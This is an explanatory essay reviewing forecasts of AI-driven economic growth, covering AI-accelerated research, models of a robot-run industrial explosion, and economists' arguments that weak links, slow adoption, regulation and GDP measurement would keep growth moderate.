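AI might speed up its own development without becoming much more useful elsewhere. The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Computers can quickly check whether a change makes training faster, so AI can try many changes and keep the ones that work. Checking whether AI has given a business good advice is much harder. Narrow capabilities could therefore accelerate while broad ones improve at an ordinary pace, perhaps for lack of suitable training data. The results might include solutions to old mathematical problems and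 much better software, with little change in messier work.

The same difference exists within AI research. In tests that AI companies publish, models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few complex debugging problems. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced. If AI improves only some of the algorithms involved in training, progress may come in "growth spurts", as Cunningham and colleagues call them. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and further improvements to the same process add almost nothing.

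Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. But narrow progress could lead to progress in other areas. An AI system used only to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either ability would help in almost any job.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

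The most direct experiment would randomly assign AI models of different ability to research teams and compare how much research the teams complete. If the models were only one index point apart, researchers would have to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent one, which would be difficult given that METR's interval for returning developers was 47 percentage points wide. With models five points apart, the gains would compound to about 54 and 101 per cent, making the difference much easier to detect.

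To address the dispute over computing power, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, though using AI labour would reduce the cost. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and compute are complements.

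Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, for a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would be the current limit. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

Simple changes could also improve surveys. METR recommends asking managers about the value of their staff's work instead of asking staff how much faster AI makes them. Epoch AI has listed the tasks involved in AI research, so surveys could ask how AI affects each one.

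Some of the missing numbers already exist inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how companies divide their research budgets between staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

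## Estimating how fast automated industry could grow

Robots, unlike software, have to be built in factories, which need steel, machine tools and electricity. The speed of an industrial explosion therefore depends mainly on how long it takes a set of factories and machines to produce another set like itself.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that an industrial explosion would begin after an intelligence explosion and be slower at first. They point out that even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, factories would take years to produce millions of them.

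### Three stages

In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them on the job and reorganise whole factories. More productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and former office workers taking manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to about tenfold. In a summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they say this could happen within a few years.

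The first two factors come from real differences between workers and between firms, but AI may not be able to remove all of them. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses much lower figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of studies of the same loop. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 per cent more from its inputs than the average one, and only about a third of the spread comes from things AI might fix, such as poor management. Better organisation would therefore raise output by a factor of about 1.2 rather than 3. With the labour elasticity of 0.7 used earlier, doubling the number of manual workers sharing the same machines would raise output by about 60 per cent. With these two lower figures, the first stage gives roughly a fourfold gain.

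In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long the number of robots would take to double. The first uses American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note says billions, evidently by mistake), so it could reproduce that capital in about two years. Running day and night under better management might cut that to a year or less. The second assumes a $100,000 robot that does six times the work of a $40,000-a-year labourer and so pays for itself in five months. New factories would lengthen this to one or two years, and cheap AI engineers might bring it back to about one. Both estimates use real prices and factories, but they assume robots that can do all the work. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

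The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines make almost anything, including copies of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that such machines could double in days or weeks. Nobody has built one, so their estimate relies on comparisons with living things and on learning curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more. If robots cost half as much to make, their numbers can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar guess, based on other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before the cost halved.

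That range is so wide that we can say little about when such speeds might arrive. Shortening the doubling time from a year to a week requires a 52-fold fall in cost. If costs halve with every doubling in the number of robots, the world first needs 52 times as many robots. If they halve every three doublings, the figure for the whole economy, it needs about 140,000 times as many. If they halve every five, it needs 380 million times as many.

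### What each industry buys from the others

Binder's calculation of the second stage is much more detailed. It uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), his 1945 projection with it of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

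Binder takes the American tables for 2017, which he arranges into 398 industries, and adds official data on the equipment and buildings that each industry holds and how fast they wear out. The total, with roads, water systems and public power plants, is about $34 trillion. For every kind of good,

output − goods used up in production − replacement of worn-out capital = growth rate × capital held.

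He then looks for the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate. The result is the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it. It is the fastest that an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests everything and nobody consumes anything. (In matrix terms, the rate is an eigenvalue and the mix of industries is its eigenvector.)

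An economy with only two industries, steelworks and machine works, is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that labour is free and that

- making $100 of machines uses up $50 of steel;
- steelworks need $2 of machines for each $1 of steel they make in a year;
- machine works need $1 of machines for each $1 of machines they make in a year;
- a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make $100 of machines a year, the economy must make $50 of steel. The steelworks therefore need $100 of machines, and the machine works need another $100. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replaces worn-out ones and $80 adds to the stock of $200, so the economy grows by 40 per cent a year. It doubles in about two years if new machines start work at the end of each year, or in 1.7 years if they start at once, as Binder assumes.

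Running machines for longer hours would greatly speed up growth. If both industries ran for twice as many hours, $100 of machines would be enough for the same output. Only $10 would wear out each year, leaving $90 to add to a stock of $100, and growth would rise from 40 to 90 per cent. This assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however many hours they run. Binder assumes the same, and finds that letting wear rise with use would lower his growth rates by 2.5 to 9 percentage points.

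### Doubling every year

Binder compares four levels of equipment use: today's, full production within existing shifts, round-the-clock emergency operation with stops for maintenance, and a theoretical maximum of 168 hours a week without stops. He thinks a robot economy would probably fall between the last two. The table gives his results as doubling times in years, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

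| Assumption added | Today's use | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| New equipment takes a month and buildings take six | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

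The result in the first row isn't specific to the United States. In the 15 other rich countries with usable data, doubling times with free labour range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 years in Germany, though these estimates use coarser tables.

In the bottom row, output grows by 26 to 77 per cent a year, a range that includes the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth. But that threshold refers to GDP, whereas Binder measures physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse.

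The cost of robots and computing has little effect on the doubling time because they would make up only about 2 per cent of output. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the physical work of about four people and that a $425,000 server does the thinking of about 130. Making both ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time at today's use from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

That test is less severe than it sounds, because the server figure assumes that matching a brain takes only 10¹⁵ operations a second. A tenfold increase just reaches the bottom of the 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ range that Restrepo cites. At the top of that range, replacing one worker would take nearly eight servers, together costing more than $3 million, and computing would no longer be a minor expense.

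### Ore, oil and electricity

As industry grows, miners have to use poorer deposits. This matters most for copper. The average copper content of its ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent. Binder estimates that mines would need twice as much capital per tonne in an economy five times as large, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical uses. Mining is also such a small part of the economy that poorer metal ores reduce Binder's growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77.

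Energy is a bigger problem, because quadrupling the economy with today's methods would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves, and burning enough coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. In Binder's model, switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and switching to nuclear power reduces it to 0.50. Four hours of storage wouldn't keep a factory running through the night, so even the solar figure may be too high.

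The table includes only a mild version of this problem. Doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.70, a much smaller drop than Binder estimates for replacing fossil fuels altogether. If growth were 0.45 and people consumed as much as in the bottom row, output would double every three years, before accounting for any construction delays. An all-electric robot economy with 2017 methods would still grow very fast, but more slowly than the headline estimate of one doubling a year.

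### Starting with today's factories

Annual doubling also requires an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent in the United States now. The United States can't switch quickly because it has too few factories that make machines for other factories.

Suppose the two-industry economy also makes consumer goods, and this third industry holds $120 of the $200 of machines. The steelworks and machine works have $40 each, and together they make $40 of new machines a year. Half of these replace worn-out machines, so the economy's capital grows by 10 per cent rather than 40. If consumer output stays constant and all the extra machines go to the other two industries, the growth rate rises each year. Capital takes nearly five years to double, and less than three to double again.

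The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does this for 71 American industries, without letting consumption fall. Binder measures growth by energy output because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. If industries run around the clock, half of output is saved and new capital takes six months to start work, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. If 30 per cent is saved and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses shortens the process by a few months at most, since most of them either produce things people need or, like houses, are of no use in a factory.

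The model starts with full automation already possible and a planner who invests perfectly from the first day. With real investors, the transition to automated industry would probably take longer. But the economy might have started moving towards automated industry before AGI arrived, which would shorten the transition.

### Industry redesigned for speed

Factories built for robots could differ greatly from those in the 2017 tables. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that industry using only current or past methods could double every four to eight months.

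The saving he trusts most comes from removing whatever exists only for human workers, especially offices. Another comes from building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so most of the machine's working life is worth almost nothing compared with having more machines now. Older methods can also help. A steel mill from 1947 needs many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery, which is a good trade once robots make labour cheap. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017.

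Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. In a simple economy with one industry,

growth rate = r × e^(−growth rate × delay),

where r is the growth rate without any delay. If r is 1 and new capital takes six months to start work, the economy grows at a rate of 0.70. If better methods raise r to 4, growth rises only to about 1.7. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. Binder assumes that AGI would remove all the time spent on permits and match the fastest construction on record in every industry.

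These gains are less certain than the basic result. Nobody has built a modern economy out of short-lived machines and methods from 1947, and Binder calls his estimate a "grab bag" of separate effects.

### What organisms and physics can show

Living things show that self-copying can be much faster than this. Some bacteria double within hours. Davidson and Hadshar prefer animals with brains as a comparison, since machines that rebuild an economy would need to respond to instructions. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

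These examples show that no law of physics prevents complex, self-copying things from doubling in weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast industry could grow. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, and they produce only more flies and rats. A machine economy would have to make its own fuel, metals, chips, vehicles and everything else. The fastest-growing algae live on sunlight and simple chemicals, but, as Binder points out in the fourth part of his series, they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

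*The AI Industrial Explosion* derives a maximum growth rate from energy requirements. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An economy powered by such panels can't double in less than about seven days, even if nothing else slows growth. In today's economy, a solar power system takes about 1.6 years to make up for everything that goes into it. Making materials with much less energy would be hard, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum.

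Binder proposes using far less material. He designs a thin plastic solar film that lasts one year, with iron-air batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. In about ten days, it would produce as much energy as was used to make it. Once he includes the factories that make it and the delays in building them, energy supply could double every 16 days. This is an upper limit on how fast one industry could grow, not a forecast for the economy. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours.

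Some critics think that limits on heat and energy rule out explosive growth. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), an essay on the blog Technosphere, argues that efficiency gains lead to more use, so total energy consumption keeps rising until physical limits stop it. Such limits restrict an economy's final size more than how fast it can grow. Covering all the world's land with Binder's solar film would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now. That leaves room for only about eight doublings of energy use, but at one doubling a year, the economy would be unrecognisable within a decade.

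### Chips and robots

The tables are a poor guide to chips. They give equipment for only about 70 broad industries, and Binder applies each figure to all the narrower industries within it. He therefore assigns chip factories much the same capital per dollar of output as other electronics makers, though they probably need much more. In the 71-industry model of the transition, the figures for electronics as a whole could hide a chip shortage. Binder later added a separate delay for industries like chipmaking, where new plants need long adjustment before they work properly, and the growth rate hardly changed. But he acknowledges in the fourth part that chips, robots and vehicles have long supply chains that might limit growth more than energy does.

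How soon chips run short depends on how many each robot needs. With round-the-clock operation, Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years. The 100 million H100-equivalent chips that Cunningham expects by 2030 could run all of them at one chip each. If each robot needed 100 chips, the same supply could run only a million robots.

Robots that can do the work don't exist yet. According to Binder, today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He argues that the missing part is control, not hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. He thinks an AI system that could do every job at a computer could also operate such machines.

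This is a reasonable argument that robots could eventually do most physical work. It is weaker support for the claim that a $30,000 machine could do the work of four people day and night, because a remote-controlled arm can be useful and still be much slower than a hand. Binder adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. Those workers would have to be able and willing to learn and do that task.

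### Who would reinvest everything

Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder expects people to invest far more once robots can staff new factories. He calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both output and consumption would double every 20 months.

He also expects competition to keep investment high. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first is more than twice as large after two years. Since industry can produce weapons, a government might not want to fall behind. Binder similarly argues that a country that allows the robots would soon outproduce a neighbour that bans them.

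But Binder's model leaves out the possibility that rivals could also sign treaties, attack each other's factories or decide that they are already safe enough. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Moorhouse's interview with Binder, and the person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

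The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues more generally against such forecasts by criticising the theory of ideas and research that Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu use. That criticism doesn't affect Binder's basic result, which assumes no new research once robots can do the work. Sceptics of his conclusion have to argue that robots won't be able to do nearly all industrial work at a reasonable cost, that there is a serious shortage the tables don't show, or that people will choose to build much less than they could.

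## Testing a growth forecast for bottlenecks and delays

Economists can expect AI to become extraordinarily capable and still forecast moderate growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they accept that standard growth theory allows output to double every year. But they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

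One recommended check is to ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is useful for testing double-digit forecasts that people quote casually. But most people's sense of how rich they could plausibly become comes from living with 2 per cent growth, so the exercise partly assumes that past growth is a good guide to AI-driven growth, which is the point in dispute.

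According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The last condition is probably not necessary. Once the robots work, Binder's robot economy doubles every year or so without new research, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's model cheap AI workers are enough for 30 per cent growth. The conditions about automation and spending are harder to do without, and most of the argument for moderate growth concerns them.

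Moll and Imas have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 14 per cent, so the bet tests the most extreme forecasts rather than their own baseline.

### Essential work that is hard to improve

Production needs many kinds of work, and plenty of one kind can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their models, growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything.

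Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for how much output rises if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Here s is the share of total costs that those tasks account for today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which must be below 1. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so making tasks that account for 90 per cent of costs limitless raises output at most tenfold. The same arithmetic applies to a job with ten equally long steps that must be done in sequence: if nine become instantaneous, the job still takes a tenth of the original time.

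Even if output can only rise tenfold, it can grow very fast until it reaches that limit. If the economy reached the limit in 10 years, it would grow by 26 per cent a year, close to the threshold for explosive growth. If it took 40 years, growth would be 6 per cent a year. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people got better at the remaining work. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how quickly automation will happen and how much work it will leave to people.

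The tenfold limit also depends on what happens to the workers whose tasks machines take over. Jones and Tonetti's formula compares output before and after "assuming no other changes", so nobody moves to the remaining tasks. Suppose instead that all the people and equipment freed by automation moved to the last tenth of the work and did it equally well. That work would get ten times as many inputs, and output could rise a hundredfold. (The hundredfold limit in Tadepalli's model of AI research assumes this kind of movement.)

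| Elasticity of substitution | Do freed workers and equipment move? | Highest output (today = 1) | Yearly growth if reached in 10 years | Yearly growth if reached in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 2.7 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 27 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.5 | No | 10 | 26% | 6% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 100 | 58% | 12% |
| 0.75 | No | 1,000 | 100% | 19% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 10,000 | 151% | 26% |

Workers can probably move between occupations only imperfectly, since a former accountant can retrain as an electrician but may not be a good one. How fast people retrain also limits how quickly output can approach the higher figures.

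Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which implies modest gains even from extreme automation. They consider infinitely productive machines that take over half of all paid work, equivalent to a third of the economy. AI might do this if it could do every job done at a computer. By their formula, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. If the displaced workers all found equally productive jobs elsewhere, it would rise by nearly 80 per cent. Spread over ten years, the smaller gain would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth and the larger one about 6.

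The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article, gives a simpler version of the argument. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 per cent. The calculation is fair if AI doubles productivity in those industries and does little elsewhere. But the article assumes that AI will hardly affect care, construction and hospitality. An AI system that could control a capable robot would affect all three.

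### How quickly machines take over

Jones and Tonetti try to measure the speed of automation from history. They estimate that American business productivity would have grown 87 per cent less between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Across industries, machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do at the same kind of work, so the economy gains when tasks move from people to machines.

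In one model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more ideas. Growth accelerates, but how much depends on which part of the past is used to set the model's speed.

If machines improve as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had never accelerated. This holds whether people eventually keep 3 per cent of tasks or none, and the two paths are almost identical for about 75 years.

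If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even this scenario is fairly consistent with Moll and Imas's claim about the next 10 to 15 years, but not with their 4 to 5 per cent baseline.

The historical estimates rest on weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the income gain by 2060 at 19 per cent.

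Critics have also challenged the model's structure. In Jones and Tonetti's model, extra capital helps only with tasks that machines already do better or more cheaply than people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows as firms invest in it, which could relieve the shortage of human labour. Cunningham objects that AGI by definition can do every task, so a weak link that AI can't strengthen could exist only before AGI. He attributes the modest growth in Jones and Tonetti's model to AGI arriving decades from now, and asks why they are confident it will take that long.

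His objection is correct as a matter of definition, but it doesn't show that AGI will come sooner. One of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades is helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. That work may be very hard to automate, even if it's possible.

However, very fast growth may not require full automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the GATE model gives annual growth above 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, though growth above 30 per cent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 per cent of them. This is less surprising if automation happens quickly. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and workers who can move freely between them, making the output of 30 per cent of tasks unlimited doubles total output. Doing this over four years would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year.

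### Weak links in research

Faster research could remove weak links in production, but research has weak links too. AI can search for a drug much faster than a chemist can, but someone still has to grow the cells and run the trial. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research in any field as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. In his main example, machines already account for about a third of research spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

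If those machines became infinitely good at what they do now, research would progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, because the rest involve microscopes, buildings and electricity, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Research would speed up much more if machines took over tasks that people do now.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Fastest possible progress (today = 1) |
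|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

Progress ten times as fast therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do now. If AI took over 60 per cent, machines would have to be 100 times as productive as they are today, and at 80 per cent about 10 times. These figures assume that laboratories can move their budgets to whatever work remains, so they are more optimistic than those from Jones and Tonetti's formula. They also describe the initial effect of better AI, which fades if ideas get harder to find.

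Some evidence for the elasticity comes from an earlier study that Benjamin Jones co-wrote, which found a typical value of about 0.5 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared teams of people with different abilities, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that his computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

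The computer example shows that speeding up one task isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about AI that takes over many tasks at once, including deciding which regression to run. The speedup will also differ by field. Progress could speed up enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, while particle physics would still need accelerators. And if research in some industries sped up tenfold while others hardly changed, the slow industries would hold back the economy as a whole.

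### Twenty years to catch up

Even when a machine can do a job, firms may take decades to use it. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, gives three examples. Electricity arrived in the 1890s and overtook steam power around 1920, but the transition wasn't complete until the 1940s. Tractors took another 20 years to spread from the American Wheat Belt to the Corn Belt. Automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace hand-operated switchboards. Rinehart expects AGI in his lifetime, but thinks explosive growth would require firms and consumers to adapt with almost no friction. People often call this wider view "AI as normal technology", after a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

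History also suggests that enormous change can show up only weakly in growth statistics. In *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen notes that electricity, consumer goods and new forms of transport remade the world in the fifty years after 1870, but he knows of no extreme figures for GDP or productivity from that time.

Slow adoption may also mean that AI raises output once and then stops adding to growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while people were installing light bulbs, then returned to its old growth rate once everyone had them. If AI eventually made the economy 50 per cent larger but took 30 years to spread, it would add only about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth during those years.

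In reply, Cunningham assumes that AGI doubles potential output, meaning what the economy could produce if everyone used the technology fully, every year. Cunningham also assumes that adoption is so slow that actual output closes only 3.4 per cent of the gap with potential output each year. At that rate, half of a fixed gap would remain after 20 years.

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth of actual output |
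|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.37 | 21% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.87 | 36% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.89 | 55% |

After five years, output is about 2.9 times its starting level, or 2.3 times if the gap closes continuously instead of at the end of each year. Eventually actual output also doubles every year, because the gap is so large that closing a small share of it is enough for very fast growth. Output then stays about four years behind where it would have been with instant adoption.

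This reply depends on potential output doubling every year, which is what AGI is supposed to cause. It therefore addresses the objection that slow adoption would keep growth ordinary even with AGI, but not doubts that AGI is coming soon. If AI instead raised potential output by 5 per cent a year, the same lag would leave actual output less than 3 per cent higher after five years.

The formula is also too optimistic about the early years, because it makes adoption quickest at the start, when the gap first opens. Under the formula, if potential output suddenly rose tenfold and stayed there, actual output would grow by 31 per cent in the first year. Real technologies usually spread slowly at first, as electricity did, while firms rebuild their factories and learn what works. A slow start could delay fast growth by years or decades. AI might shorten this stage by planning the changes itself,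 but again only if it is already very capable.

Tamay Besiroglu, debating the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, points to the many poorer countries that have grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones. These cases show that a society can reorganise itself at that speed. But those countries could copy factories and institutions that already worked elsewhere, and the first economy to use AGI would have nothing to copy. Clancy, in Cunningham's summary of the debate, expects machines to take over tasks slowly, and experiments and regulation to hold growth back. He also thinks the simplifications in economists' models may no longer be harmless when growth is far outside past experience.

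### Rules and incumbents

Regulation slows adoption further. Firms need permits for data centres, and professionals need licences. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that ideas already spread from the most productive firms to others more slowly than they used to, and that large firms often use state power to hold off competitors.

Cunningham expects the pressure against such rules to grow with the amount of output they prevent. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, also thinks that licensing might slow growth for a while, but that some jurisdiction would eventually let robots do every job they do better than people. He still finds it entirely plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated rules could hold growth back a lot for two or three decades. Moll and Imas write about a shorter period, the next 15 years, so their view is compatible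 with Trammell's view of the long run.

A rule's effect on growth depends on what it restricts. Suppose potential output doubles every year. A tax or permit system that kept actual output at a quarter of its potential would delay growth by two years but wouldn't change the growth rate after that. But a law that reserved an essential tenth of all tasks for people would create a weak link that limited output for as long as the law lasted. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output could rise no more than ten- or a hundredfold.

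Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine arguments against explosive growth, including one based on regulation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. There could still be a large chance that at least one of the obstacles they considered will delay it.

### What people would still buy from people

Some customers may want a human teacher, therapist or waiter even if a machine is just as good. No improvement in AI could remove this kind of weak link, because the customer is paying for the person. Moll and Imas list demand for such services as one reason people might spend a shrinking share of their income on what machines produce.

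Cunningham replies that for two centuries people have mostly switched from human-made things to machine-made ones, such as from local musicians to recordings and from tailors to factory-made clothes. Cunningham also argues that even if people kept paying for human services, the output of everything else would still double every year, and workers would receive a larger share of income.

The historical trend is good evidence that cheap substitutes win in many markets, but weak evidence about what people with a hundred times today's income would buy. His other reply is right about factories but not necessarily about GDP. If most spending goes to human services, those services largely determine measured growth, however many goods machines make.

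Longer lives could strengthen this effect. The Korea Times article predicts that AI will help people with chronic diseases live longer before it makes comparable progress against dementia. More of the workforce would then have to work in elder care, where productivity grows slowly.

A lack of buyers could also slow growth. If machines replaced workers, income would go to owners, who save more of it. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul 2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment, and that the shrinking consumer market might then no longer reward AI innovation. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's site, works through several models and concludes that output would probably not fall. Weak demand could still push growth towards the low end of current forecasts, though governments have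 ways to counteract it. Binder expects rivalry between countries to keep investment high, which would push growth up.

### When abundance disappears from GDP

GDP growth can stay low even while machines transform what an economy produces. To calculate real growth, statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending:

growth of real GDP = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity).

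If people spend 20 per cent of their money on a good and its quantity rises by 1 per cent, that increase adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. When a good becomes abundant, its price usually falls. If its share of spending falls too, further increases in its quantity add less to growth.

Suppose an economy produces only machine-made goods, whose output doubles every year, and human services, whose output stays constant. People initially spend 90 per cent of their money on the goods, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5.

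| Year | Goods at the end of the year (start = 1) | Share of spending on goods at the start of the year | Real GDP growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 4 | 82% | 69% |
| 3 | 8 | 69% | 53% |
| 4 | 16 | 53% | 36% |
| 5 | 32 | 36% | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.7% | 0.9% |

In the tenth year, factories again double their output of everything they make, but GDP grows by less than 1 per cent. Over the decade, the quantity of goods rises a thousandfold and GDP just under tenfold. That is close to the limit given earlier for an economy in which output from 90 per cent of tasks becomes unlimited, with human services as the bottleneck here.

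GDP growth should slow if people with a thousand times as many goods really do get little from another doubling. Trammell shows that GDP is a good measure of prosperity if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget the same way whether rich or poor. But a starving person spends a far larger share on food than a billionaire does, and once such differences matter, GDP can move in the wrong direction.

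In his example, an economy at first produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose quantity eventually grows by 1 per cent a year. As people get used to having plenty of food, they spend a larger share of their money on music. GDP grows by 4.2 per cent when music takes a fifth of spending, 3 per cent when it takes half, and 1.4 per cent when it takes nine-tenths. Growth approaches 1 per cent, even though people have exactly as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

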